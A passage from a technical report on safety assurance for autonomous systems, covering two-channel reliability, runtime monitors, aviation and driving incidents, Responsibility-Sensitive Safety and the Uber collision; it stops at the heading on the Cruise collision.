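Engineers can never be certain that a guard has no faults. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) shows how to account for that doubt when calculating reliability. The work grew out of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The complex system runs about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody thought it plausible to call it faultless. It was required to fail no more than once in every thousand times the reactor needed to shut down. The simple system is hard-wired and does much less, so engineers might reasonably believe that its design has no faults.

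Let pA be the probability that the complex system fails on a given demand, and pB the probability that the simple system is faulty. There are four cases:

| | Simple system is fault-free | Simple system is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| **Complex system works** | Reactor shuts down | Reactor shuts down |
| **Complex system fails** | Reactor shuts down | Reactor may not shut down |

Only the last case is dangerous. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst about it, namely that a faulty simple system fails every time the complex one does. The probability that the reactor does not shut down is then at most the probability that the complex system fails and the simple one is faulty. Whether the simple system has a fault is a fixed fact about its design, which is the same on every demand. If pA is known, learning that fact does not change the chance that the complex system fails on this particular demand.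 The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied:

chance of failure ≤ pA × pB

If pA is 10⁻³ and pB is 10⁻², the pair fails on at most one demand in 100,000. (Rushby's later lecture notes loosely describe the second factor as confidence that the simple system is not faulty. It is the opposite, 1 minus that confidence. With 0.99 in place of 0.01, the formula would give almost no benefit.)

Multiplying two systems' failure rates does not reliably give the rate at which both fail, because some demands are harder than others. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1% of demands are hard, and that each system fails on a tenth of the hard demands and never on the easy ones. Each then fails on one demand in 1,000, and multiplying the two rates gives one in a million. But even if the systems fail independently of each other on the hard demands, they fail together on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of all demands,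 which is one in 10,000, or 100 times the product. Experiments have confirmed that programs written for the same task by separate teams cannot be assumed to fail independently.

For the drone, the guard and its fallback take the place of the simple system. If the network would cross the fence on one flight in a thousand, and there is a 1% chance that the guard or fallback is faulty, the drone will cross on average on at most one flight in 100,000. There is a 99% chance that the guard and fallback work and no drone of this model ever crosses, and a 1% chance that every drone of the model has the same fault and may cross as often as once in a thousand flights. The survival formula from earlier in the report also applies, with c as the confidence that the guard and fallback are fault-free, so the chance that no drone ever crosses stays above 99% however many flights they make.

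The theorem also shows how good the main controller has to be. Rushby writes that the safety argument for simplex needs little or no reliance on the main controller, while Hobbs and colleagues warn that a guard does not remove the need for some confidence in it. If the network headed for the fence on every flight, the formula would give a limit of one crossing in a hundred flights, which is the chance that the guard is faulty. The 99% floor would not change. A poor network therefore matters only if the guard is faulty, but in that case it matters a great deal.

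### Causes that defeat both parts

So far pA and pB have been known numbers. In practice an assessor has to estimate them, and bad news about one may be bad news about the other. If the complex system fails a test because the engineers misunderstood what the reactor needs, they may have made the same mistake in the simple system. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability C that some common cause defeats both:

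chance of failure ≤ C + (1 − C) × pA × pB

British nuclear guidance recommends claiming no less than 10⁻⁵ for common causes. With that value for C and the earlier figures for the two systems, the limit is about 2 × 10⁻⁵, and half of it comes from common causes. Improving both systems until pA and pB are 10⁻⁴ reduces their product to 10⁻⁸, but the total is still about 10⁻⁵. On these assumptions, the method cannot get near the 10⁻⁹ per hour that aviation uses as a guide. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that either such extreme claims should be distrusted or their own treatment of common causes is too crude.

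They also report a method that Littlewood developed with Andrey Povyakalo to avoid using C. An assessor who is 95% confident that pA is below 10⁻⁴, and 90% confident that pB is below 10⁻⁴, can be 85% confident that the pair's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸. The method multiplies the claims and adds the doubts. It is valid even if the assessor's beliefs depend on each other, but it doesn't limit the failure probability in the remaining 15% of cases. As in Strigini's example of the missions, those cases could contribute nearly all the risk.

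A value for pB is hard to justify because, as Littlewood and Rushby admit, nobody has experience in assessing probabilities of this kind. Finding c poses the same problem, but it is smaller here because a guard can be simple enough to verify by computer proof. In his slides *Architecture, Arguments, and Confidence*, Rushby aims for a pB of 10⁻³. He expects most of the remaining doubt to come from mistakes in translating the intended property into logic, and allows only about 10⁻⁴ for errors in the proving software. People have found two bugs in the core of HOL Light, a respected prover, that could have let it accept a false proof, even though that core has only about 400 lines of code. *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, extends the method to a simple system that is only "quasi-perfect", meaning that any faults it has would almost never cause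 a failure.

### Missed alarms and false alarms

A reactor can reach a safe state by shutting down. But many aircraft systems have to keep working, so their monitors raise an alarm and leave other equipment or the pilots to respond. Littlewood and Rushby extend their theorem to this arrangement. The rate of missed alarms is at most the main system's failure rate times the probability that the monitor is faulty, plus an allowance for equipment they share, such as sensors.

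False alarms are harder to control. A missed alarm matters only when the main system fails, which is rare, but a faulty monitor can raise a false alarm at any time. If false alarms are dangerous, Littlewood and Rushby think the probability that the monitor is prone to them may have to be as low as 10⁻⁶. That limit could rise to about 10⁻³ if thorough testing showed that even a faulty monitor would rarely raise them. A false alarm makes the drone stop over the solar panels for no reason, but it could cause a rear-end collision if the system were a car on a motorway.

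An attempt to avoid false alarms probably contributed to a fuel emergency on an Airbus A340 on 8 February 2005. The aircraft was flying over Europe from Hong Kong to London when two of its four engines stopped. The crew found that the tanks feeding those engines were empty and the tanks for the other two were very low, although there was plenty of fuel elsewhere in the aircraft. They landed safely at Amsterdam.

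Two computers controlled the pumping of fuel between the tanks. They compared their condition, and the healthier one was supposed to send the commands. Both had known faults on this flight, but the rules still allowed the aircraft to take off. The computer judged healthier could not send anything, so its correct commands never reached the pumps.

A separate device could detect low fuel levels. But the aircraft's warning computer ignored that device unless it detected that both fuel computers had failed, and it had not detected this. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers wanted to prevent false alarms, because a working fuel computer had more sensor data and could estimate the levels better. This rule made the monitor depend on the system it was supposed to check. The accident investigators recommended letting the device give a low-fuel warning whatever the state of the fuel computers.

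Littlewood and Rushby would also have monitored whether the fuel was properly distributed among all the tanks, with the aircraft in balance and enough fuel near the engines, instead of checking for a low level in the engine tanks. A low level is a late sign of trouble, and checking the distribution would probably have raised the alarm much earlier in the flight, with little risk of false alarms. They take this property from the safety case instead of the fuel computers' own requirements, because aviation software usually meets its requirements and the mistakes are often in the requirements.

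Even a faultless monitor can do harm if it checks the wrong property. On 12 May 1997 the pilots of American Airlines flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls. A monitor that checked the aircraft's data connections for faults treated any reported roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of bad data. The aircraft was actually rolling that fast, but the monitor triggered an automatic reset, and the pilots' main instrument displays went blank for a while during the recovery. The monitor had worked as specified, and a lower pB would not have helped, because the theorem takes the monitored property as given. Engineers have to show separately that the property is a good sign of danger, including in emergencies, when readings that are normally impossible may be true.

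### Ground-collision avoidance

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on F-16 fighters is a guard that has to deal with all these problems. The pilot is the unassured main controller. Auto GCAS repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began a recovery now, and compares this path with a stored terrain map plus a safety margin. If the path would meet the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. It always uses this manoeuvre, which engineers could verify in advance and pilots know from their training.

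In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor was shouting at him over the radio to recover when Auto GCAS, which had been on these jets for less than two years, took over. It pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

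The developers ranked the system's requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere with the pilot, and prevent collisions. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and one told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground at various speeds and angles and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The engineers concluded from the pilots' choices that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

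This order of priorities limits the protection Auto GCAS provides. The pilot can interrupt the recovery, reduce the safety margin for low flying or turn the system off. Auto GCAS also stays inactive during landing and refuelling, when the aircraft is too slow, and when equipment it depends on has failed. An assurance case can therefore claim only that it prevents collisions outside these situations. A stricter system would support a stronger claim, but it would save fewer pilots if they switched it off.

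Standards now apply the same design to other aircraft. According to Hobbs and colleagues, ASTM F3269, a standard for unmanned aircraft, places the main burden of verification on the monitor, the switching logic and the fallback, so that regulators can accept a main controller too complex for existing rules. Guidelines for larger aircraft already allow a similar approach. According to Littlewood and Rushby, a system that needs the highest level of assurance can combine a monitor assured to that level with a main part assured two levels lower.

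The F3269 design allows several fallbacks, which can conflict. An aircraft might need to descend to avoid another aircraft but climb to avoid a hill. Two guards that are each correct could issue contradictory commands, and proving each one safe on its own would not reveal the conflict. Engineers have combined ground and mid-air collision avoidance in one system that considers both dangers before choosing a manoeuvre, but how best to combine fallbacks is still a research question.

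Learned controllers are an obvious use for such designs. Researchers already put guards, which they call shields, around neural networks during training, so that the network can learn by trial and error without wrecking the machine. Bloomfield and Rushby favour guards over attempts to make the learned part itself trustworthy, and they suggest guarding complicated guards with simpler ones. The drone and the F-16 are favourable cases because the fence and the ground stay where they are and a map shows where. A car's guard has to see other road users, which usually requires machine learning too. (A later section takes up that problem.)

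### When no fallback is safe

A fighter in a dive can usually pull up, but once ice had blocked the airspeed probes on Air France flight 447, nobody could guarantee that any manoeuvre was safe. The autopilot, an assured controller, handed control to pilots who had lost an essential instrument, which is the reverse of a simplex design. The pilots' instructions for this situation were to hold the aircraft's pitch and thrust constant, which is difficult in cloud and turbulence. The automatic throttle locked the thrust, but the pilot flying disabled it.

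Rushby suggests that a future autopilot could offer to hold the aircraft straight and level while the pilots look for the cause. But neither the autopilot nor a monitor can be sure this is safe without knowing the airspeed, which determines whether the aircraft is in the recoverable region. He suggests that the autopilot use the airspeed estimates described earlier, with fixed settings for pitch and thrust as a last resort. The estimates could be poor because satellite navigation measures speed over the ground. If the wind has changed by 15 metres per second since the probes froze, the calculated airspeed will be wrong by the same amount.

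An assurance case for this autopilot cannot meet the usual standard. Rushby would rather accept weaker evidence than an incomplete search for what could go wrong.

The search for dangers should be protected because a team can do nothing about a danger it never considered. A team that knows its airspeed estimates are poor can test them, improve them and warn the pilots. In a thorough search for flight 447, engineers would have asked what happens if a pilot disables the locked thrust, and what happens if he does not realise that he lacks information. A formal analysis cited by Rushby explains the pilot's error by the second problem. Engineers could work on both problems without knowing the airspeed, perhaps by making warnings clearer.

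Accepting weaker evidence can leave a known risk out of the argument. In Rushby's method, once the evidence for a claim passes a threshold, the claim counts as a fact in the rest of the argument. Suppose the team is only 80% sure that the fallback will keep the aircraft under control after the probes freeze. If the team lowers the threshold to 80% and proceeds as before, it will conclude that the aircraft is safe without accounting for the one-in-five chance that the fallback will fail.

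The team has to carry the fallback's chance of success through to the top claim. For a target of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, a fallback that works four times out of five is enough only if aircraft lose their airspeed data at most once in 200 million hours. A fallback that works 99 times out of 100 would allow one loss in 10 million hours. If losses are more frequent, a more careful search for hazards won't be enough to meet the target, and the manufacturer needs better probes or a better fallback.

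Rushby presents weaker evidence as an alternative to a weaker claim, but here the two are nearly equivalent, because weak evidence that the aircraft will stay under control justifies only the claim that it probably will. This is clearer in Bloomfield and Rushby's later classification of residual doubts, where a one-in-five chance of losing the aircraft would be a significant doubt. The team would have to eliminate or reduce that doubt unless it could show that the probes almost never freeze.

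## Unpredictable surroundings: assumptions and checks on them

The drone's guard could rely on the fence staying in place. A self-driving car following another car also needs room to stop, but how much depends on what the driver in front does, which nobody can forecast. Engineers can still make an assurance case for the car. They state an assumed limit on what the driver in front will do, prove that the car is safe if the driver stays within that limit, and check during operation whether drivers do.

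Computer scientists call the first two steps assume-guarantee reasoning. Rushby (2008), in *Runtime Certification*, writes the result as a theorem:

A1, …, An, S ⊢ R

The A's are assumptions about the world, S is the system, R is the requirement, and ⊢ means that R follows strictly from the rest. The argument for the level crossing had this form, with assumptions about the speed of trains and the behaviour of drivers. If the engineers had assumed that trains never exceed 80 km/h, the proof would have been easier, but the assumption would have been more likely to be false. Bloomfield and Rushby write that finding and stating the assumptions about a system's surroundings is often the most difficult and fault-prone part of engineering it.

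### Keeping a safe distance

Engineers at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance technology, applied this reasoning to traffic. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), appeared in Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua's *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). It turns five rules of common sense into mathematics:

1. Do not run into the car in front.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
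3. Wait for others to give you right of way.
4. Take care where you cannot see far.
5. Avoid a crash whenever you can do so without causing another.

For the first rule, let v be the car's speed, t its response time, a its greatest acceleration and b the braking it can count on. Let u be the speed of the car in front and h the hardest that car will brake. On a single lane, the smallest safe gap is

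vt + ½at² + (v + at)² / 2b − u² / 2h

or zero if this is negative. The first three terms are the same as in the drone's rule for handing over before the fence. The last term is the distance the leader covers while it brakes to a stop, and it depends on the assumption about how hard the leader can brake.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s. The follower takes up to 0.5 seconds to respond, may accelerate at up to 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s². The engineers assume the leader never brakes harder than 8 m/s².

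- Distance covered before braking: 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 10.25 metres
- Distance needed to stop from 21 metres per second: 21² / (2 × 4) = 55.125 metres
- Distance the leader covers: 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres
- Safe gap: 10.25 + 55.125 − 25, or about 40.4 metres

The proof uses the worst case the assumptions allow, in which the leader brakes at full strength while the follower is still accelerating. Because the leader brakes harder than the follower, once the follower is the faster car it stays faster until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end, and the formula covers both moments. To extend this to a whole journey, RSS requires the follower to respond to any unsafe gap by braking at 4 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. A car that always does this will never hit a leader that keeps to the assumed limit and does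 not reverse.

In heavier traffic, the car can calculate a separate acceleration limit for each neighbour and obey the lowest. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had to choose their definitions carefully to make this possible. If the definitions also required drivers to speed up when someone approached fast from behind, a car between two others might have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a computer-checked proof of the rule for following another car. It also derives monitors from the mathematical model to check whether cars in a simulation move as the model assumes. The monitors are useful because the proof does not apply to cars that move differently.

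If the leader brakes at 10 m/s², it stops in 20 metres instead of 25, so the follower needs a gap of 45.4 metres. A follower only 40.4 metres behind that brakes at just 4 m/s² will hit the stationary leader at about 6 metres per second. It could avoid the crash by braking at 4.4 m/s², but the proof no longer guarantees that it will.

The follower cannot determine how hard the leader can brake. To be safe in every case, it would have to treat every car in front as stationary and stay 65.4 metres behind, which is more than three seconds at this speed. That gap would be enough even if a comet stopped the leader instantly, an example that *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) gives of what the model leaves out. But Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that traffic could not flow normally with such gaps, and they want regulators to choose reasonable limits.

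A braking limit of 8 m/s² serves two purposes. It is a rule of the road that sets what drivers are entitled to expect from each other, and a regulator can establish it by decree. It is also a forecast of how hard cars will brake. Passengers' safety depends on that forecast being correct, which a regulator cannot guarantee by setting the rule.

### "Not the cause of a collision"

The goal of RSS is that a car should never help cause an accident and should be able to compensate for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues base this on the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Some collisions would still be unavoidable for a car that follows RSS, such as when it is surrounded on a motorway and the other cars all close in. They observe that the only way to avoid such situations is to stay in the car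 park. If every road user followed the rules and the assumptions held, there would be no collisions.

*Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) states that no car can ensure absolute safety by its own behaviour. It describes a more modest guarantee, that the car will not cause a collision within the next one or two seconds.

The new claim is much easier to justify, but it no longer implies safety. If a drunk driver rams the car and kills its passengers, the claim still holds. In the notation used earlier for the drone, P is no longer contained in S. An assurance case for the passengers must therefore add the chance that someone else breaks the rules, which RSS does not estimate. Hasuo grants that expecting no accidents is unrealistic, because human drivers may not comply.

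A driver who brakes at 10 m/s² to avoid a child has broken the assumption, but few people would say she had done wrong. If a self-driving car that kept exactly the gap the regulator prescribed then runs into her, it seems odd to hold her responsible. The fifth rule helps a little, because it requires the self-driving car to brake harder than 4 m/s² if it can.

Manufacturers have a financial reason to prefer a claim about causes. Hasuo notes that uncertainty about liability is a heavy burden on companies that want to sell automated driving, and that under RSS they would know in advance which accidents they must answer for. The numbers in the formula therefore matter to people other than engineers. Assuming a lower maximum for the leader's braking allows shorter gaps and faster traffic, and shifts responsibility for some crashes from the follower to the leader.

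*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) argues that where RSS should draw the line between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a particular society accepts. The paper also objects that RSS states its rules as equations of motion, without a logical form from which anyone could derive their consequences, and it offers a logic of obligation and permission to provide one.

Several organisations are trying to standardise such assumptions. Hasuo singles out the work on IEEE 2846, a standard for the assumptions about other road users used in safety models for automated driving. A shared standard would at least let two manufacturers' cars rely on the same limits when they meet, but it would not by itself show that human drivers keep to those limits.

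RSS is also limited because each rule covers one kind of scenario, such as following, cutting in or crossing, and there are a huge number of scenarios. Hasuo suggests using the rules in a simplex architecture, where the safe distance determines when the guard takes over and the required braking is the fallback. If the car enters a scenario that has no rule, the main controller operates on a best-effort basis. Engineers can keep adding rules without invalidating the proofs of existing ones, but the guarantee won't cover every scenario until the list is complete.

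### Operational design domains

Engineers can shorten the list by restricting the system's operational design domain, the stated set of conditions in which it is allowed to operate. For a robotaxi, this might be the mapped streets of one city, at speeds up to 60 km/h, when there is no snow or ice. Each restriction rules out some possible runs, so engineers have less to predict.

Sometimes a restriction removes the hardest part of the problem. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a driverless shuttle bus that would normally share its route with cars and pedestrians. If the operator gives it an isolated track, it no longer needs a sophisticated AI system to interpret its surroundings.

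A case that relies on a restricted domain also has to show that the system stays inside it. If snow begins to fall halfway through a robotaxi's journey, the car has to detect it in time and respond safely, and stopping in the middle of a busy road may not be safe. If the case assumes dry roads, it might be wise to end the journey when the temperature approaches freezing, before there is any ice to detect.

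Even a domain as small as a car park can contain surprises. In *Autonomics*, Harel, Marron and Sifakis (2019) consider a robot that parks cars. They think customers would be right to ask whether it would notice a child left in a car or a pet asleep underneath one, and how it would react if somebody chased it, shouting. They ask how engineers can assure anyone that such a system is safe "before many complex conditions are even conceived".

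The domain can also change after the engineers have described it. In *Safe AI*, Rueß and Burton (2022) call surroundings "open" if nobody can specify them fully enough to define the right behaviour for every set of conditions. They warn that new conditions can appear over time. An assumption about braking distances that was cautious ten years ago may be too optimistic once better tyres and brakes are common.

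The system may cause some of these changes itself. Harel and colleagues suggest that people might keep further away from robots than from other people, or might take more liberties with them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use a similar effect to argue against relying on simulation. Suppose a simulator has predicted one driving program's accident rate almost perfectly, and the company then installs a new program that very occasionally does something odd and confuses human drivers. The simulator's earlier predictions did not depend on modelling such confusion, so their accuracy is no evidence that it will predict the resulting accidents.

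### Rare situations and unlisted ones

On his web page at SRI, the research institute where he works, Rushby mentions a set of test scenarios in which 26 cases covered half of all pedestrian accidents and 5,287 cases covered the other half. He had only heard of this set and does not identify it, so the figures are best treated as an illustration. On average, each of the 26 common cases would account for about 2% of accidents, and each of the others for less than 0.01%.

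Even then, a system that passed all 5,313 tests could behave badly in slightly different situations. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues compare this with overfitting in machine learning, where a system does well on the examples used to develop it but badly on others.

Still, engineers can work through the rare cases in such a set because they are listed. *Perpetual Assurances for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Weyns, Bencomo and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes uncertainty that people are aware of from uncertainty that they are not. The leader's hardest braking is of the first kind, since engineers know they need the value but don't know what it is. They can measure it on many cars, choose a cautious limit and calculate the consequences of a mistake. Raising the limit from 8 to 10 m/s², for example, adds five metres to the gap.

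Designers can do none of this for a danger nobody has thought of. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any set of tests would have included a pedestrian thrown under the car by another vehicle, as happened with the Cruise robotaxi. If the designers had not considered this, they had no quantity to measure and no limit to make more cautious. A larger following distance would not have helped. Rueß and Burton call specification gaps that arise this way "ontological" uncertainty. Some general precautions, such as driving slowly near people, reduce the harm from both listed and unlisted dangers, but nobody can calculate how much they help with the unlisted ones.

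Statistics can give a rough idea of how much a list leaves out. According to a method developed by Alan Turing and I. J. Good, the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind is roughly the share of past observations that were the only ones of their kind. If 40 out of 1,000 recorded accidents were unique, the next accident has about a 4% chance of being unlike any on record. The estimate assumes that the world stays the same and that people agree on what counts as a new kind of accident, and it can't be used to predict what the new accident will be.

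Once somebody describes a new danger, engineers can add it to the list and treat it like the others, though this takes longer than it sounds. Harel and colleagues point out that engineers may lack a language precise enough to describe a situation, and that even with a good description they may not know what the system should do.

### Checks during operation

Writing assumptions as the premises of a theorem has a practical benefit. Once they are in a formal language, software can generate monitors for them automatically. Rushby proposes that systems check three things while they run:

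| What the monitor checks | Example for a car following another | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| An assumption | Has the car in front braked harder than 8 m/s²? | Assumptions nobody wrote down or no sensor can check |
| Familiarity | Is the system behaving in a way it never did in testing? | Dangers that look normal |
| A safety property | Is the gap smaller than the safe distance? | Trouble that has not yet affected the gap |

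A broken assumption is an early warning and may be harmless. For example, if the leader brakes at 10 m/s² when the follower is 80 metres behind, the follower has plenty of room. Rushby therefore suggests a range of responses, from recording the event to starting a repair.

He also gives an example of an assumption that a monitor could not have checked. On 1 August 2005 a Boeing 777 was flying near Perth, Australia, when the unit that supplied its autopilot with air and motion data restarted itself. Two of the unit's accelerometers were faulty, but the designers of the restart procedure had assumed that at most one would be. The autopilot began to respond to essentially random inputs, and the aircraft made a series of wild movements. A monitor could not have counted the faulty accelerometers, because a computer cannot always tell that a component is faulty.

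The familiarity check comes from computer security, where programs look for viruses by watching for unusual behaviour. Engineers record how the system behaves in testing, and the monitor raises an alarm when it departs from that record. Security programs can derive normal behaviour from the code of the program they protect, because a virus changes that behaviour. Rushby explains that this does not work for detecting mistaken assumptions, which are already built into the program, so the record has to come from successful tests.

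This check can give early warning of a danger that nobody listed, but it cannot distinguish new dangers from harmless new situations. A car that stopped for every unfamiliar sight would be useless, and sometimes a hazard to others. When the more likely explanation is a harmless gap in testing, Rushby would only log the event, so that engineers can see which situations they need to test.

Safety properties are the most direct thing to check, because the monitor can detect a violation without identifying its cause. If the gap to the vehicle ahead is too small, the car should brake, whether the cause is that vehicle braking hard, a patch of ice or something no one has considered. However, the warning comes only after the danger has begun to develop.

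### Safety performance indicators

Some checks are useful even if the car never reacts to them. Safety performance indicators measure whether the claims in an assurance case hold in service. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a claim that a self-driving car will not hit pedestrians, partly because it leaves a metre of space around them. If one car often comes closer than that, its sensors may be dirty or faulty. If the whole fleet does, the design or the argument is probably flawed. UL 4600, a standard for evaluating autonomous products, has extensive requirements for such indicators.

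The same method can test an assumption about the world. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company assumes the vehicle ahead will brake harder than 8 m/s² only once in 10 million kilometres. Its 1,000 cars each drive 200 kilometres a day, so it expects one such event every 50 days. It decides to investigate if four occur within 50 days, which would happen only about 2% of the time if the assumption were correct. If the true rate is ten times higher, an event will occur every five days on average, and the fourth will come after about 20 days. A single car would take about 55 years to record four events at that rate.

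Most of these events will not cause a collision. If one in a hundred does, the company would wait 500 days on average for the first collision. Counting events that precede accidents therefore gives a much earlier warning than counting accidents, provided the two are connected. Accident counts are still necessary because they can reveal a cause for which nobody defined an indicator.

An alarm is more useful if engineers know which part of the safety argument it affects. *Using Safety Contracts to Verify Design Assumptions During Runtime* (2018) describes a way to record this in advance. The designers of an automated factory vehicle assume a failure rate for each component, and a "safety contract" links each assumption to the parts of the argument that depend on it. If a component fails more often in service than the designers assumed, the contract shows what they have to reconsider.

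A company that uses these indicators is planning for the discovery that it was wrong, even though its case is supposed to be indefeasible. Bloomfield and Rushby reconcile the two by requiring indefeasibility of the critical claims and using the indicators to watch lesser ones. If doubt about a lesser claim spreads to a critical one, they conclude that the case, rather than the standard, was deficient. This is consistent, but it means that a company may not learn that its case never met the standard until the system is in service.

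### Certificates and arguments that change in operation

A conditional safety certificate is meant for systems that first meet in operation, when no engineer is there to write an assurance case for the combination. Engineers approve a set of guarantees beforehand, each with its conditions, and the systems check those conditions when they meet.

For example, a lorry leading a convoy might limit its own braking to 6 m/s² and guarantee this to any vehicle with a working radio link to it. With the same figures as before, a follower could then drive 32 metres behind the lorry instead of 40.4. If the radio link fails, the guarantee lapses and the follower is more than eight metres too close. The designers can solve this by making the lorry keep to its limit for another two seconds. If the follower takes half a second to detect the failure and then brakes gently at 1 m/s², it will have slowed to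 18.5 metres per second by then. At that speed its gap is safe again, even if the lorry brakes at 8 m/s².

Rushby imagines a more ambitious version in which medical devices attached to the same patient exchange their assurance cases and adjust their behaviour to avoid interfering with each other in ways that endanger the patient. Here too, the devices can check only the conditions included in their cases, so the check would pass even if they interfered in a way that neither case covers.

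A dynamic assurance case goes further by changing the argument itself as evidence arrives. Weyns and colleagues divide the evidence into two parts. Engineers collect the first before operation, for components and surroundings that are fairly certain. The running system produces the second by measuring uncertain quantities, updating its models and checking whether the requirements still hold. People may have to supply some of the new evidence, and they must be able to read the result. Weyns and colleagues add that the tools that produce evidence in operation need their own assurance, since a faulty checker could approve a dangerous change.

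Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, recommend that every assurance case for an autonomous system address whether the system will stay trustworthy as its surroundings, its condition and the threats to it change. They want people to know how a vehicle will adapt before it goes on the road. A regulator therefore also has to approve the procedure for updating the case.

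Rushby uses the deliberately provocative name "runtime certification" for gathering some of the regulator's evidence during operation instead of beforehand. He gives the example of an automated system that replaces one of an airliner's two pilots. The system asks the human pilot to lower the landing gear and waits for a signal that the wheels are down and locked. If the signal does not come within a reasonable time, the system could repeat the request, lower the gear itself or abandon the landing. Programming a response to every such situation would be difficult and error-prone. Some researchers would instead have the system work out its actions from general rules of flight and verify each plan before carrying it out. Engineers would check the rules and the planning method in advance.

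Such a system could handle combinations of events that no programmer had considered, but its plans are correct only relative to its model of the aircraft and the world. If the model omits ice in the airspeed probes, the system can verify a plan that stalls the aircraft. Rushby proposes runtime certification in addition to assurance before operation, mainly for emergencies outside the conditions the designers anticipated, where the alternative may be no assurance at all.

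### Before the response takes effect

However good the checks are, some time passes between an assumption becoming false and anything responding. Weyns and colleagues require a system to finish updating its assurance arguments before it begins any operation that the old ones do not cover. A company can meet this requirement when it chooses the change itself, such as moving its cars to a new city, and sometimes when the change is gradual, such as the temperature falling towards freezing.

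If the driver in front suddenly brakes harder than assumed, a monitor detects the broken assumption only after the braking has begun, when the following car can no longer gain the five metres it lacks. Only the car's reserve braking capacity, if it has any, can then protect the passengers. The proof assumes that the car brakes at 4 m/s². If it can brake at 8 m/s², it will stop more than 20 metres behind the car in front. The reserve may be much smaller on a wet road, so an assurance case that depends on it also needs evidence about tyres and road surfaces.

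The system can save time by not looking for the exact cause of a fault. Rushby describes Faultfinder, a NASA system for diagnosing faults in jet engines, where only four actions were available: leaving the engine alone, throttling it back, stopping it, or setting off its extinguisher. Faultfinder only had to diagnose a fault well enough to choose among them. This also gives some protection against unforeseen faults, because they may still call for one of the four actions.

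For a fleet, the period can last for weeks. In the earlier example, the company needed about 20 days to notice that leaders were braking too hard ten times as often as it had assumed. If it takes another ten days to increase the cars' following distance, there will be about six such events in the meantime, with a 6% chance of a collision. If the assurance case relies on the indicators to catch mistaken assumptions, it should include this risk. The company could reduce the risk by giving every car a larger gap as soon as it starts to investigate, and restoring the original gap if the alarm turns out to be false.

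An emergency response can also break someone else's assumption. If a self-driving car has to brake at 10 m/s² to avoid the car in front, the car behind may be following at a distance that is safe only if the self-driving car brakes at no more than 8 m/s².

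## Monitors that depend on machine perception

A car can check the gap to the vehicle in front only if it has detected that vehicle and measured the gap correctly. Self-driving cars usually do both with machine learning, so a monitor may depend on the same kind of opaque component it is meant to check.

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two kinds of knowledge that a guard needs. One is general knowledge of how things move, such as how quickly a car can stop, which engineers can write down and check. The other is a model of the car's current surroundings, including the road layout, vehicles, pedestrians and signs. The guard checks each proposed action against this model. Even a perfectly verified guard will approve a turn into a cyclist if the model leaves the cyclist out.

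An assured guard uses no machine learning, either to perceive the world or to act. The geofence around an unmanned aircraft is an example, because a conventional navigation system supplies the aircraft's position and a conventional guidance system can turn it back. An unassured guard relies on machine learning, usually for perception. A car has no instrument that directly measures where pedestrians are, so a monitor has no independent source of truth against which to check the car's machine-learned perception.

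### The Uber collision

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo with an experimental Uber driving system hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had cameras, radars and a lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed how the software classified her:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
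|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

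Each time the classification changed, the software ignored the object's earlier positions when it predicted a new path. It treated anything classified as "other" as stationary and expected vehicles and bicycles to follow their lanes. It could predict that someone would cross outside a crosswalk only while it classified them as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

A guard using this perception data would have found nothing in the car's way until 1.5 seconds before impact. At 1.2 seconds, the software recognised an emergency, but avoiding the collision would have required harder braking than its limits allowed. It then held off braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because of concerns about false alarms, and then planned only a gradual slowdown. The human operator, who was supposed to step in, had spent five of the last six seconds looking down.

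Uber's car could have stopped in time without identifying the pedestrian, as long as it detected that something was moving steadily towards its lane. At 3.9 seconds before impact, it was 74 metres away and travelling at 20 metres per second. Within the system's own limits on braking, it could have stopped in about 42 metres. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes. The classifications were poor, but they led to a fatal crash because of ordinary rules about tracking and braking, which engineers could have examined without understanding the neural networks.

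### The Cruise collision

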